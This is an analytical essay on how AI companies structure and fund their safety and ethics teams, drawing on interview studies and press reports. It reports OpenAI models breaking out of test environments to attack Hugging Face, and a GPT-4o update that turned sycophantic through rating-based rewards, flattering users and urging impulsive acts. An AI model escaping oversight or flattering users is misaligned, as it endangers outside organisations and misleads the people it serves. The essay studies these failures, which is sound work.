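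An executive's backing can change this. Interviewees at several companies said particular leaders had given them staff and money, or had taken their side in negotiations over a release. But that support disappears if the leader leaves or the company cuts costs, and some interviewees lost their jobs before or after they took part in the study. Rakova and colleagues (2021) had earlier identified weak, unaccountable decision-making and a haphazard, reactive choice of projects as major obstacles, and a team that depends on one friendly executive faces both.

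### The dispute over Superalignment's computing power

At an AI company, teams also compete for computing power. Safety researchers need the same chips that other staff want for training new models and serving customers, so every safety experiment visibly leaves fewer chips for that work.

OpenAI tried to settle this competition in advance. In July 2023 it created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, over four years. Fortune reported in 2024, citing several people familiar with the team, that Superalignment never got close to that much. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

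According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team received only about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Tech Brew gives neither the source of that figure nor any reply from OpenAI. The evidence that the team got much less than it expected is fairly good, since the accounts agree and one comes from a team leader, but the exact percentage is less certain.

The wording of the promise makes the dispute harder to settle. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and 200 units by the following spring. If the promise gave the team a fifth of the 2023 capacity from the start, the team should have had 20 units, or 10% of the total by spring. If it meant a quantity of work to spread evenly over four years, the team was due only 5 units at a time, or 2.5% of the total, and OpenAI could have left most of it until later. A share of 1–2% would be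 far short of 10% but not far off 2.5%. (The capacity figures are invented.)

Most people would take "20%" to mean something closer to the generous reading. A promise that the company could put off until the last year would have done little to help a team hiring researchers in the first year. Anyone negotiating for such a team should get the total, the schedule and the type of hardware in writing, and agree who will report how much the team has used.

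### Decoupling

Organisational researchers call the gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does "decoupling". Companies adopt policies because regulators, customers or journalists expect them, while daily work still follows older pressures. This can happen without anyone lying. Ahlawat and colleagues note that in a large company divided into silos, even the staff may believe that the organisation has changed.

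Ren and colleagues distinguish two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, the company has a rule and doesn't follow it, as when a team skips a mandatory bias review to meet its launch date. In means-ends decoupling, staff follow the rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, one expert in the Chinese study received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a model would reproduce any of them. A model could pass that test and still give dangerous advice that contains none of the listed terms.

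The two forms need different fixes, because stricter enforcement helps only with a rule that would work if people followed it. An auditor can discover a skipped review by asking for the paperwork, but that check won't catch a useless review, because its paperwork will be complete.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result in American companies "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release. Their interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely disrupts anyone else's work, while fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. A company can therefore have good tests, detailed documents and a respected ethics team but make few changes to its products.

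### What 161 studies support

Interviews with 26 or 17 people cannot show how common these problems are. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. The studies also describe small teams, short deadlines, and pushback from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Startups have more trouble than large companies.

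Before 2023, fairness testing was often the work of one motivated employee responding to bad publicity. More recent studies describe dedicated staff, established testing procedures and companies that count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. But Deng and colleagues warn that such changes can become symbolic if they don't affect product decisions.

So many studies leave little doubt that practitioners feel their work is treated as a low priority. The studies are weaker evidence on whether companies get the balance wrong. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, while only three reported observing people at work through contextual inquiry and only two used controlled experiments. The interviewees were mostly engineers, responsible-AI specialists and designers. Far fewer were executives, lawyers or product managers, who often argue the other side. Five of the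 review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind it covers.

Most of the studies also concern older machine learning, such as systems that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues say that generative AI remains substantially understudied and that researchers should examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Applying the studies' findings to a catastrophic-risk team is therefore an inference. Such a team may be stronger than a typical responsible-AI team because it can point to thresholds in a published frontier safety policy. It may also face more pressure because its findings can affect the release of the company's most important product.

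### Arguments that win, and what they leave out

Safety and ethics staff do win some arguments, often by presenting a harm as a problem the company already wants to solve. An earlier interview study led by Wesley Hanwen Deng identified two related tactics. As Ahlawat and colleagues describe them, "bridging" uses teaching and documents to explain ideas such as fairness to product teams, while "piggybacking" adds ethics checks to an existing procedure, such as a privacy review. Piggybacking helps because product teams already expect that procedure to cause a delay. At one company in the American study, the responsible-AI review had become a release step alongside the privacy, accessibility and security reviews.

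An appeal to regulation was the most effective argument in that study. One interviewee recommended using the legal department as an arbitrator, because a single lawyer who says the law requires something can override any number of unhappy executives. In Allison's terms, the lawyer changes the bargain by removing an option. Deng and colleagues found that companies also create policies and roles when they expect regulation that is not yet in force.

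Safety and ethics teams can also appeal to product quality. If a chatbot invents facts or insults its users, customers may leave, so the safety and product teams want the same fix. Some interviewees used this argument tactically, to avoid a debate about values, while others sincerely believed that an ethical product was a better one.

The table applies both arguments to four invented cases.

| Harm | Appeal to regulation | Appeal to product quality | Probable result |
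|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reveals customers' personal data | Strong | Strong | The team gets engineers quickly |
| A chatbot invents the titles of books | Weak | Strong | The team gets support if enough users notice |
| A system shows job advertisements to fewer women | Strong | Weak | Lawyers take up the case |
| A chatbot gradually shifts the opinions of willing users | Weak | Weak, since users may enjoy the conversations | The problem waits for a scandal |

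The last row shows the drawback of relying on these arguments. One product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". It is also hard to win support for fixing harms to small groups, even when the fix would hurt nobody. An engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement, but the product team objected that this was too small a part of the platform to affect the team's main targets.

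Winning on these terms can also change what a team does. One interviewee's team worked on explaining AI decisions to people until the company moved it to legal compliance. In the interviewee's view, the team then stopped serving the people who used the products and served the business instead. The easiest way to reduce legal risk can itself cause harm. For example, when a company blocks words that refer to a social group, it also removes the group from its system's answers.

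Companies can come to treat the legal minimum as their target. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because it expected regulators to go after the worst offender. One engineer's remark doesn't show how a whole industry behaves, but the reasoning is plausible wherever enforcement is rare.

Companies also give ethics staff unusual freedom to change products in a crisis, such as during an election or after bad publicity. That freedom is temporary, but the work can continue afterwards. One engineer turned an emergency measure for sorting sensitive content into a broader project. A team has a better chance of doing the same if it has a costed proposal ready before the crisis. But teams cannot choose which crisis comes, so this approach works better for harms that make news.

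### Rivalry among the safety teams

Regulation and crises help some of these teams more than others, which gives them reasons to compete. Catastrophic-risk teams can cite laws such as California's Senate Bill 53, and trust and safety teams can cite thousands of user reports. A responsible-AI team that has no discrimination law or scandal to cite has to rely on persuasion.

A product executive might allow three weeks for safety work before a launch. The catastrophic-risk team wants two of those weeks to strengthen a biology filter, the trust and safety team wants two to build an abuse detector, and the responsible-AI team wants two to correct errors in Portuguese. Each team then has an incentive to describe the harm it works on as the most serious and the others as speculative or minor. The executive hears three specialists disagree about what safety requires, and can choose the least expensive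 request without feeling guilty.

The contest also keeps teams from proposing better options. The filter, the detector and the Portuguese corrections might all need the same set of labelled conversations, which one group of engineers could prepare in a week, but no team wants to spend its own allowance on work that helps the others. If the three leaders agreed on a ranked list before they met the executive, they would lose some independence, but the executive would find it much harder to play them off against one another.

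Budgets are probably the strongest cause of rivalry and the hardest to document. Some people in the industry claim that companies have moved money from trust and safety to AI safety. The available account comes from a vendor that sells to safety teams. It may know its customers' budgets well, but it also has a commercial interest in telling them where the money is going.

Even accurate budget figures could be misleading. When a company moves its moderators and investigators into a new department with "AI" in the name, the trust and safety budget falls although the same people do the same work. The total can also stay the same while spending moves from investigators to model testers. Judging the claim would require comparing the tasks each budget paid for before and after the change and identifying which ones stopped.

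### Warnings against a release date

In the best-documented recent case of a lost argument at a frontier company, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests (New York Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the newspaper's account as reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The two employees said that no additional security protocols followed. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other organisations.

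This is better evidence than most because the reporters saw the messages, but an email exchange may leave out what executives discussed elsewhere. A Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that employees said the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the everyday security decisions. The employees therefore seem to have reached the right level of the company, but access to executives was not enough.

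OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them and acts on flaws that outside researchers report. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its security faster. He described the company's general procedures but did not explain why the executives put the schedule first in this case.

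Other accounts suggest the disagreement is older and wider. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some internal security concerns predate the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and criticised its practice of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as systems become more capable, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

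Raising ethical concerns can also put individual employees at risk, especially those from marginalised backgrounds, as Ali and colleagues found. Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 allege that it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

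In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that staff used to be able to disagree openly, and that the handling of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The three have a stake in the dispute, and outsiders can't yet tell whose account of the dismissals is right. But if colleagues even suspect that people were dismissed for speaking up, some will keep the next warning to themselves.

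### When the losing team is wrong

The people who gave the warnings may have been mistaken, although all of these accounts make it easy to side with them. Safety staff see the possible harm from a product more clearly than its benefits, and they rarely bear the consequences of a delay. Other people in the company may know that a feature is valuable to users, or that a cheaper safeguard would be enough.

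Many of the ethics staff who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues accepted this. Several saw their job as providing information and thought that product managers should make the final decision, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. One agreed with releasing a new technology as an openly experimental product, because some mistakes were tolerable and everyone expected them. But two interviewees in the same study who worked on generative AI said that people inside the company already knew about certain problems that dominated the news after a release, and that the company had not made fixing them a priority.

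News reports can't show whether executives judge safety warnings well, because reporters look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong. Suppose staff at a company give 50 warnings in a year, 5 of them about problems that will cause serious harm if nobody acts. The executives act on 10 warnings and overrule the other 40. If they choose no better than chance, they will overrule about 4 of the 5 serious warnings. If they judge well, they will overrule perhaps only 1. In both cases, reporters could find a disaster that followed an ignored warning. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to follow up all 50 warnings, including the ones that came to nothing.

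A warning can be reasonable even if no harm follows. If a fault has a one in ten chance of causing an accident, an executive who ignores it will look right nine times out of ten.

The reason an executive gives at the time for overriding a warning is often more informative than the outcome. An executive who says "We can detect this misuse within an hour and switch the feature off" is responding to the warning itself, and the safety team can test whether the claim is true. "We have to ship on time" could be said in reply to any warning, trivial or grave. The reported reply to OpenAI's two employees and the applied scientist being told that it did not matter what they found are both bad signs, because they suggest that the content of the warning had little chance of affecting the decision.

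Sometimes both sides are right. A safety team may predict a harm that will mainly affect people outside the company, while an executive predicts that a delay would cost the company more than the harm will. Better evidence won't settle that disagreement. The outcome changes only if a law or a lawsuit makes the company pay for the harm, or if the person deciding has a duty to take it into account.

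## Choosing where the teams report

When a safety team and a product team disagree, the dispute moves up to the first person who manages both. Depending on the company, that person may be the chief executive or a head of research with a launch date to meet. The reporting line also affects how early the safety team finds out what the company is building.

Companies have four main options. They can keep separate specialist units, embed safety staff in research or product teams, put all the teams in one safety organisation under a senior executive, or place them under legal or public affairs. Large companies usually mix these. OpenAI and Google have changed their arrangements several times in the past few years.

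### Specialists need stronger links

In 1967 Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School published a study of ten manufacturing companies, six in plastics, two in packaged foods and two in containers. They measured differentiation, meaning how much the departments within each company differed in their goals, time horizons, formality and ways of dealing with colleagues. They also measured integration, meaning how well the departments worked together. More of one usually meant less of the other, because people who think differently find it harder to cooperate, but the best-performing plastics companies had a lot of both.

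Those companies had put more effort into connecting people. The container business changed slowly, its departments thought fairly alike, and managers could settle most disagreements through the ordinary chain of command. In plastics, researchers thought years ahead, while production managers thought only days ahead. The successful plastics companies added permanent cross-department teams and a separate department to coordinate the others. Its staff did best when their outlook lay between those of the departments they coordinated and when colleagues respected their knowledge. People in these companies tended to argue their disagreements out instead of smoothing them over.

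Ten companies from the 1960s are a small base for a general rule, and a profitable company may just have more money to spend on coordinators. Still, the finding fits AI companies well. Trust and safety analysts and catastrophic-risk researchers work to time horizons at least as far apart as those of the groups in the study, and a company that wants both has to pay for the people and meetings that connect them. That cost can rise quickly with the number of units, because the number of pairs to connect grows from 3 with three units to 21 with seven.

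### Separate specialist units

A specialist unit gives experts their own leader, control over their own hiring and some protection from quarterly targets. It is most useful for research whose results may be years away. When the same person has to study how to control future models and fix faults that customers are complaining about, the faults will usually take priority, so it helps to assign the two jobs to different people. A unit can also hire specialists, such as virologists, whom a product manager probably wouldn't think to hire.

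The likely failure of a separate unit is isolation. Its staff learn about products late, and their findings pass through several hand-offs before anyone can use them. The unit is also easy to close, because it has a name and a visible cost that an executive looking for savings will quickly find.

It is a sign of isolation when product teams first see the unit's findings in a published paper, or when the unit's staff hear about a launch at the same time as customers. An outsider could ask the head of the unit which product changes in the past year would not have happened without it. If the head lists reports instead, the unit probably has good researchers but little influence.

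### Embedding staff in research or product teams

Embedded staff see plans while those plans are still easy to change. In *Building for our AI future*, an April 2024 note to employees, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was moving responsible-AI teams "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Embedding also removes hand-offs and lets engineers ask someone at the next desk a quick question that they would never have sent as a formal request.

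But the manager who wants to launch on time may also write the embedded person's performance review. Few people will keep objecting to a plan when the person behind it decides their pay. Embedded staff also stop seeing what happens in other products. If a company spreads 12 bias specialists over six product groups, each group gets two, and the specialists may not notice that all six groups have the same problem.

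The decline can be hard to see because nobody announces it. Safety staff gradually take on ordinary product work, and managers fill vacancies with general engineers. After a year or so, the company can no longer say how many people work on a given risk. It also helps to count written objections. If they stop soon after the staff move, either the products have improved a great deal or staff have become reluctant to object.

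### One safety organisation

If all three kinds of team are in a single organisation, one senior executive is in charge of them. That executive can settle the rivalry between them before it reaches a product manager, and can fund work that all of them need. One leader with access to the chief executive is also likely to have more influence than three middle managers without it.

When the teams share one leader, urgent work tends to crowd out work with no deadline. Abuse cases arrive every day, so the leader borrows two researchers from that work for an incident, returns them late, and borrows them again the next month. Senior executives may also stop hearing about disagreements among the specialists, since they get one summary from the leader. If the leader leaves or falls out with the chief executive, all the teams lose their advocate at once.

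The best thing to watch is how staff spend their time. If the share spent on incidents rises every quarter, the long-term work is shrinking, regardless of what was planned. It is also a bad sign if a series of memos to senior executives records no dissent, because specialists with such different training should sometimes disagree.

Who manages the leader also matters. A safety chief who reports to the chief executive can take a dispute with the head of research to someone above both of them, but one who reports to the head of research has to ask that same person to settle it.

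### Legal or public affairs

A safety team in the legal department can gain some of the lawyers' authority, because appeals to regulation often work where other arguments fail. The team is also further from the managers whose bonuses depend on a launch. The legal department needs to understand the test results anyway because of laws such as California's Senate Bill 53.

If the teams report to the legal or public affairs department, the company may come to treat their findings as legal or political problems, and give lower priority to harms that break no law. Lawyers may ask staff to put less in writing, because a plaintiff could later obtain the documents. If the company is telling legislators that its models pose little risk, an alarming test result is awkward for a public affairs department that manages the testers.

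Testers who used to open a new model themselves may have to request access, or may get it weeks later than before. Communications staff may start editing technical findings, and oral briefings may replace written ones. If the engineers then leave and policy specialists replace them, the team will struggle to test the next model properly, even if the headcount stays the same.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

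Dave Willner, the head of OpenAI's trust and safety division, stepped down in July 2023. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three specialist teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays a report by The Information. The teams were Safety Systems, which would work on deploying models safely; Preparedness, which would assess their dangers; and Superalignment, which already existed.

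OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, and the remaining members joined the company's wider research effort (Morris, 2024). In October the company also disbanded AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence, and distributed its staff among other teams, according to Miles Brundage, who led the team (Fortune, 2024). Fortune also reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had already left by August.

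Fortune also reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side. She was doing much of the work of Lawrence and Lorsch's integrating department, probably without the title. She announced her departure on September 25, 2024. The company lost a mediator as well as an executive, but an organisation chart would have shown only the empty executive post.

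On the same day, Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the leader of a new team, Mission Alignment, whose task was to promote the company's stated mission that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. It lasted less than a year and a half. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved its seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". (Platformer's columnist discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic.)

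OpenAI still had about 200 safety staff after the closures, according to Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee. He gave the figure during the court battle between Elon Musk and Altman, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Kolter listed groups for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy, as well as teams that carry out investigations. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but this doesn't show which projects ended.

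In July 2026 OpenAI brought its safety and research teams together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which relays the memo from Wired. The arrangement combines a single safety organisation with embedding in research. It should give safety staff an early view of new models, but Glaese now has to judge disputes between two groups whose results she is responsible for.

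According to the Financial Times, OpenAI then ended its Preparedness team and handed the team's subjects to senior staff in existing teams, as part of "streamlining" before selling shares to the public. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, and a spokesperson described research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. All of them report to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety".

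After the denial, Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for inaccurate information, and it now lists Dylan Scandinaro's departure as head of preparedness as the only change. Constantin kept the original article and added a correction above it, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division by subject. According to the IT blog Fame Systems, which also relies on the Financial Times, Scandinaro had led the team only since February and was moving to the safety of AI systems that help build their successors.

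Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a team. The same people may still be working on the same subjects, as OpenAI says, even if the group no longer has its own leader. For judging the design, it matters more who compares a cyber risk with a biological one and decides which needs more staff. The head of Preparedness was the obvious person to do this. By OpenAI's account, Jain is now responsible for it, along with the rest of safety.

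OpenAI's account also leaves some risks without a named owner. The three areas match the capabilities tracked in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. The newer Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, but the spokesperson mentioned no leader for manipulation and, under loss of control, mentioned only self-improvement. These risks may well have owners, since the spokesperson was asked about only one team. A regulator could find out by asking OpenAI for names.

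Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left during the same period, according to *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, published by Tom's Guide on August 11. Bakalar had held the post for only about a year, CTech reported. Losing one person can do as much damage as closing a team if that person holds most of a company's formal authority on ethics.

The public evidence doesn't establish that this history is a steady retreat from safety, since researchers can do the same work under a new manager and some of the closed teams were small. But the company clearly lost continuity, along with several leaders who could speak solely for one kind of risk. The Safety Advisory Group has been more durable and is the closest thing OpenAI has to a permanent integrating body. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends removing senior leadership's power to overrule it. David Robinson's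 complaint about releasing first and fixing later also concerns how the company makes decisions, which a reorganisation would not necessarily change.

### Google's reorganisations

Google, by contrast, started with central control. In February 2021 it put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) describes the change as an attempt to stabilize the teams after the dispute over the departure of Timnit Gebru, who had co-led the ethical AI group. Two years later Google merged its main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind but kept responsible-AI work in a different division, Google Research, under James Manyika (Fortune, 2023). The people studying fairness therefore reported to a different executive from the people building the most capable models.

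In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible-AI teams in Research to DeepMind. Google had also recently moved other responsibility teams into its central trust and safety group, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai expected clearer accountability and a better flow of information between models, products and users. The plan was sensible because models and products need different kinds of checking, but it left Google with two centres of responsibility work, which had to keep each other informed.

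DeepMind itself then became less separate from Google. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing independence.

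Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Despite its name, the team does catastrophic-risk work, testing Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It also studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Drecksler (2026) summarises the Journal's account in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of the work of the teams building Gemini, Google's main family of models. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but the company turned them down.

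Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. This is reasonable, and the move would address the separation between model and product reviews. But it also reverses the priority of 2024, when Pichai wanted these staff near the models. A single reporting line can't fully keep staff close to both the models and each other, so the result depends on what access to unreleased models the team kept when it moved.

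The evidence for the transfer is strong, since the Journal saw the internal email, but the consequences are much less certain. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) puts the move in early September and reports that staff also worry about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Three months is too short to judge these fears, and people may dislike a new manager for reasons unrelated to safety. Their predictions are specific enough to check if Google publishes the dates on which the team received each new Gemini model before and after September, and how many requests for access the model builders refused.

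Helen King, DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, has co-chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that reviews the laboratory's research and projects, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. If the leaders of the transferred team keep a seat on the council, they can stay directly involved in DeepMind's decisions rather than depend on colleagues in another division to tell them what is planned.

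### Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic

In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and embedded most of its members in the group building generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*, which introduces a podcast about Anthropic, describes a different problem in Meta's trust and safety work, where the company repeatedly put resources into a problem and the resources later seemed to disappear. This is a journalist's judgement and not a budget analysis, but it shows why a design should specify how long the funding lasts.

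Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which set company-wide principles, but cut people who helped product teams apply them. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that the company had laid off its ethics and society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. One former employee said product staff often couldn't tell how the office's principles applied to their own work. The team did what Lawrence and Lorsch call integration, and Microsoft saved money by cutting it even though the specialists it kept were the ones who most needed that help.

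Anthropic combines a broad Safeguards organisation with smaller research units. One of these, the societal impacts team, had nine people at the end of 2025, in a company of more than 2,000. Its members describe their job as finding and publishing "inconvenient truths" about how people use AI and how it may be affecting their mental health, jobs and elections. The Verge doubts whether such a team can stay independent, or even survive, when its findings embarrass the company or annoy the government. Publishing gives the team some protection, because outsiders would notice if it stopped publishing. Nine people can't attend every product meeting, so the team's influence depends on whether someone else in the company is responsible for acting on what it publishes.

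### Picking a design

These cases can help a company choose which failure to guard against, but they don't show which design is best, because no company tried two designs under the same conditions. If safety staff learn about products too late, the company should move some of those staff closer to the engineers. If they learn in time but keep losing arguments, the company should change who they report to.

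For a large company with several products, the most defensible arrangement is probably one safety organisation whose head reports to the chief executive, with some of its staff embedded in product and research teams. The embedded staff would take their daily tasks from the engineers they work with, but the safety organisation would write their performance reviews and set their pay. That keeps most of the benefits of working closely with those teams without letting a product manager punish staff for objecting. The same organisation can include a small research unit with its own budget. The legal department should receive the test results and have the power to raise an alarm, but it doesn't need to manage the testers.

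A company of 60 people needs much less reporting structure, because the chief executive probably works in the same room as everyone else. It might embed almost all its safety staff in other teams and give one senior person the right to take any concern to the chief executive.

When a company changes its reporting lines, staff who relied on personal contacts for information have to rebuild those contacts, and some of the people who understood the old arrangement leave. If a team takes six months to recover its working relationships and the company reorganises every 18 months, the team spends a third of its time recovering. An imperfect reporting line that lasts four years may work better than three good ones in succession, provided that someone fixes its weaknesses.

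### One budget for frequent and catastrophic harms

Even a stable merged organisation has to divide its money between harms that happen every day and harms that may never happen. An invented example shows why this is hard. Frequent harms, such as scams and harassment, cost 500 units a month, counting harm to people outside the company as well as costs to the company itself. A catastrophe would cost 10 million units, and the catastrophic-risk staff put its chance at 1 in 10,000 each month. Its expected cost is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability:

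10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 units a month

On these figures, the catastrophe is the larger problem. But if the chance is really 1 in 100,000, as a colleague then argues, the expected harm falls to 100 units and frequent harms become the top priority.

| Monthly chance of a catastrophe | Expected cost per month | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Catastrophe |
| 1 in 20,000 | 500 | Neither |
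| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Frequent harms |

Experience can't settle the argument. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a month, the company has about a 99.6% chance of getting through three years without one. If the monthly chance is 1 in 100,000, that figure is about 99.96%. The two probabilities are so close that three years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence about which estimate is right.

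When the teams had separate budgets, they argued openly about money. In a merged team with one formula, the easiest way to win the same argument is to change the probability of a catastrophe. Estimates of frequent harms come largely from case records, which are hard to dispute, and everyone may agree roughly how bad a catastrophe would be. The probability is a judgement, and small adjustments to it compound. Suppose it is the product of three numbers: a 1 in 10 chance that a capable person tries to misuse the model in a given month, a 1 in 100 chance that the person gets past the safeguards, and a 1 in 10 chance that the attack then works. Halving any one of them is enough to make the catastrophic risk equal to the frequent harms. Dividing each by a little more than two reduces the total tenfold.

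This can happen without dishonesty, because each adjustment may be defensible, and an analyst who knows which answer will save a colleague's job may find the evidence for it more convincing. Catastrophic-risk staff, for their part, have reason to prefer the higher estimate. The review of the threat model then becomes a negotiation over budgets, though it still looks technical, and executives who see only the final figure won't know that anyone disagreed.

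Companies do make estimates of this kind. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not yet from harmful manipulation. A manager who ranked risks by expected harm would have no figure for manipulation and could easily treat the missing figure as zero.

Ranking whole problems by size is also a poor way to divide a budget, which should go where the next few engineers would prevent the most harm. Suppose five engineers could either cut frequent harms by a fifth, preventing 100 units of harm a month, or cut the chance of a catastrophe by 30%. The second option would prevent 300 units a month on the higher estimate of that chance and 30 on the lower one, so the better choice still depends on which estimate is correct. But if they could cut the chance by only 5%, they would prevent at most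 50 units, and should work on frequent harms whichever estimate is correct. This calculation is worth doing before anyone spends a month refining the probability.

### What reserved budgets change

A reserved budget sets aside a minimum for each kind of work before the estimates come in. Suppose the merged team has 60 engineers. Its head could guarantee 20 of them to frequent harms and 20 to catastrophic risk, then divide the other 20 according to the estimates. Changing the estimated probability of a catastrophe could then move at most 20 engineers instead of all 60. Analysts on both sides would have less to lose from an unwelcome estimate, so it would be easier for them to be honest.

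If the lower probability is correct, some of the engineers reserved for catastrophic risk would have prevented more harm elsewhere. People can also disagree about the size of the reserve, although the company has to argue about it only once a year. A senior executive outside the merged team should set it, ideally before the new estimates are ready, so that nobody can work backwards from the answer they want.

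Responsible-AI work probably needs its own reserve. A filter that wrongly refuses questions in Portuguese does harm every day, but it hardly appears in the 500 units because few of the people affected will report it. It isn't a catastrophe either. If the budget followed expected harm, the team that studies such errors would have to compete for funding with a figure that everyone knows is too low, against two much larger ones.

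The reserve has to cover computing power as well as people, and it has to specify dates, as the Superalignment dispute showed. The head of the merged team also needs some freedom to move staff in an emergency. One workable rule would let the head borrow reserved engineers for up to six weeks and require the executive who set the reserve to approve longer loans in writing.

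## Making one launch decision from several reviews

Before each release, a company has to make one decision from findings that come in different forms. The catastrophic-risk team may bring a test score, the trust and safety team a list of likely scams, and an experienced tester only a feeling that something is wrong. OpenAI had to weigh a similar mix of findings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update went badly, and the company published an unusually candid account of why it had gone ahead.

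### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day.

The fault seems to have come from several changes that had each looked like an improvement. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with a set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

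Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were poor at detecting a model that was bad for well-meaning ones.

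The expert testers, who talk to each new model at length in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", were less comfortable. Some reported that this model felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

The launch process also had no specific test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. As a result, the review lacked relevant knowledge that people at the company already had.

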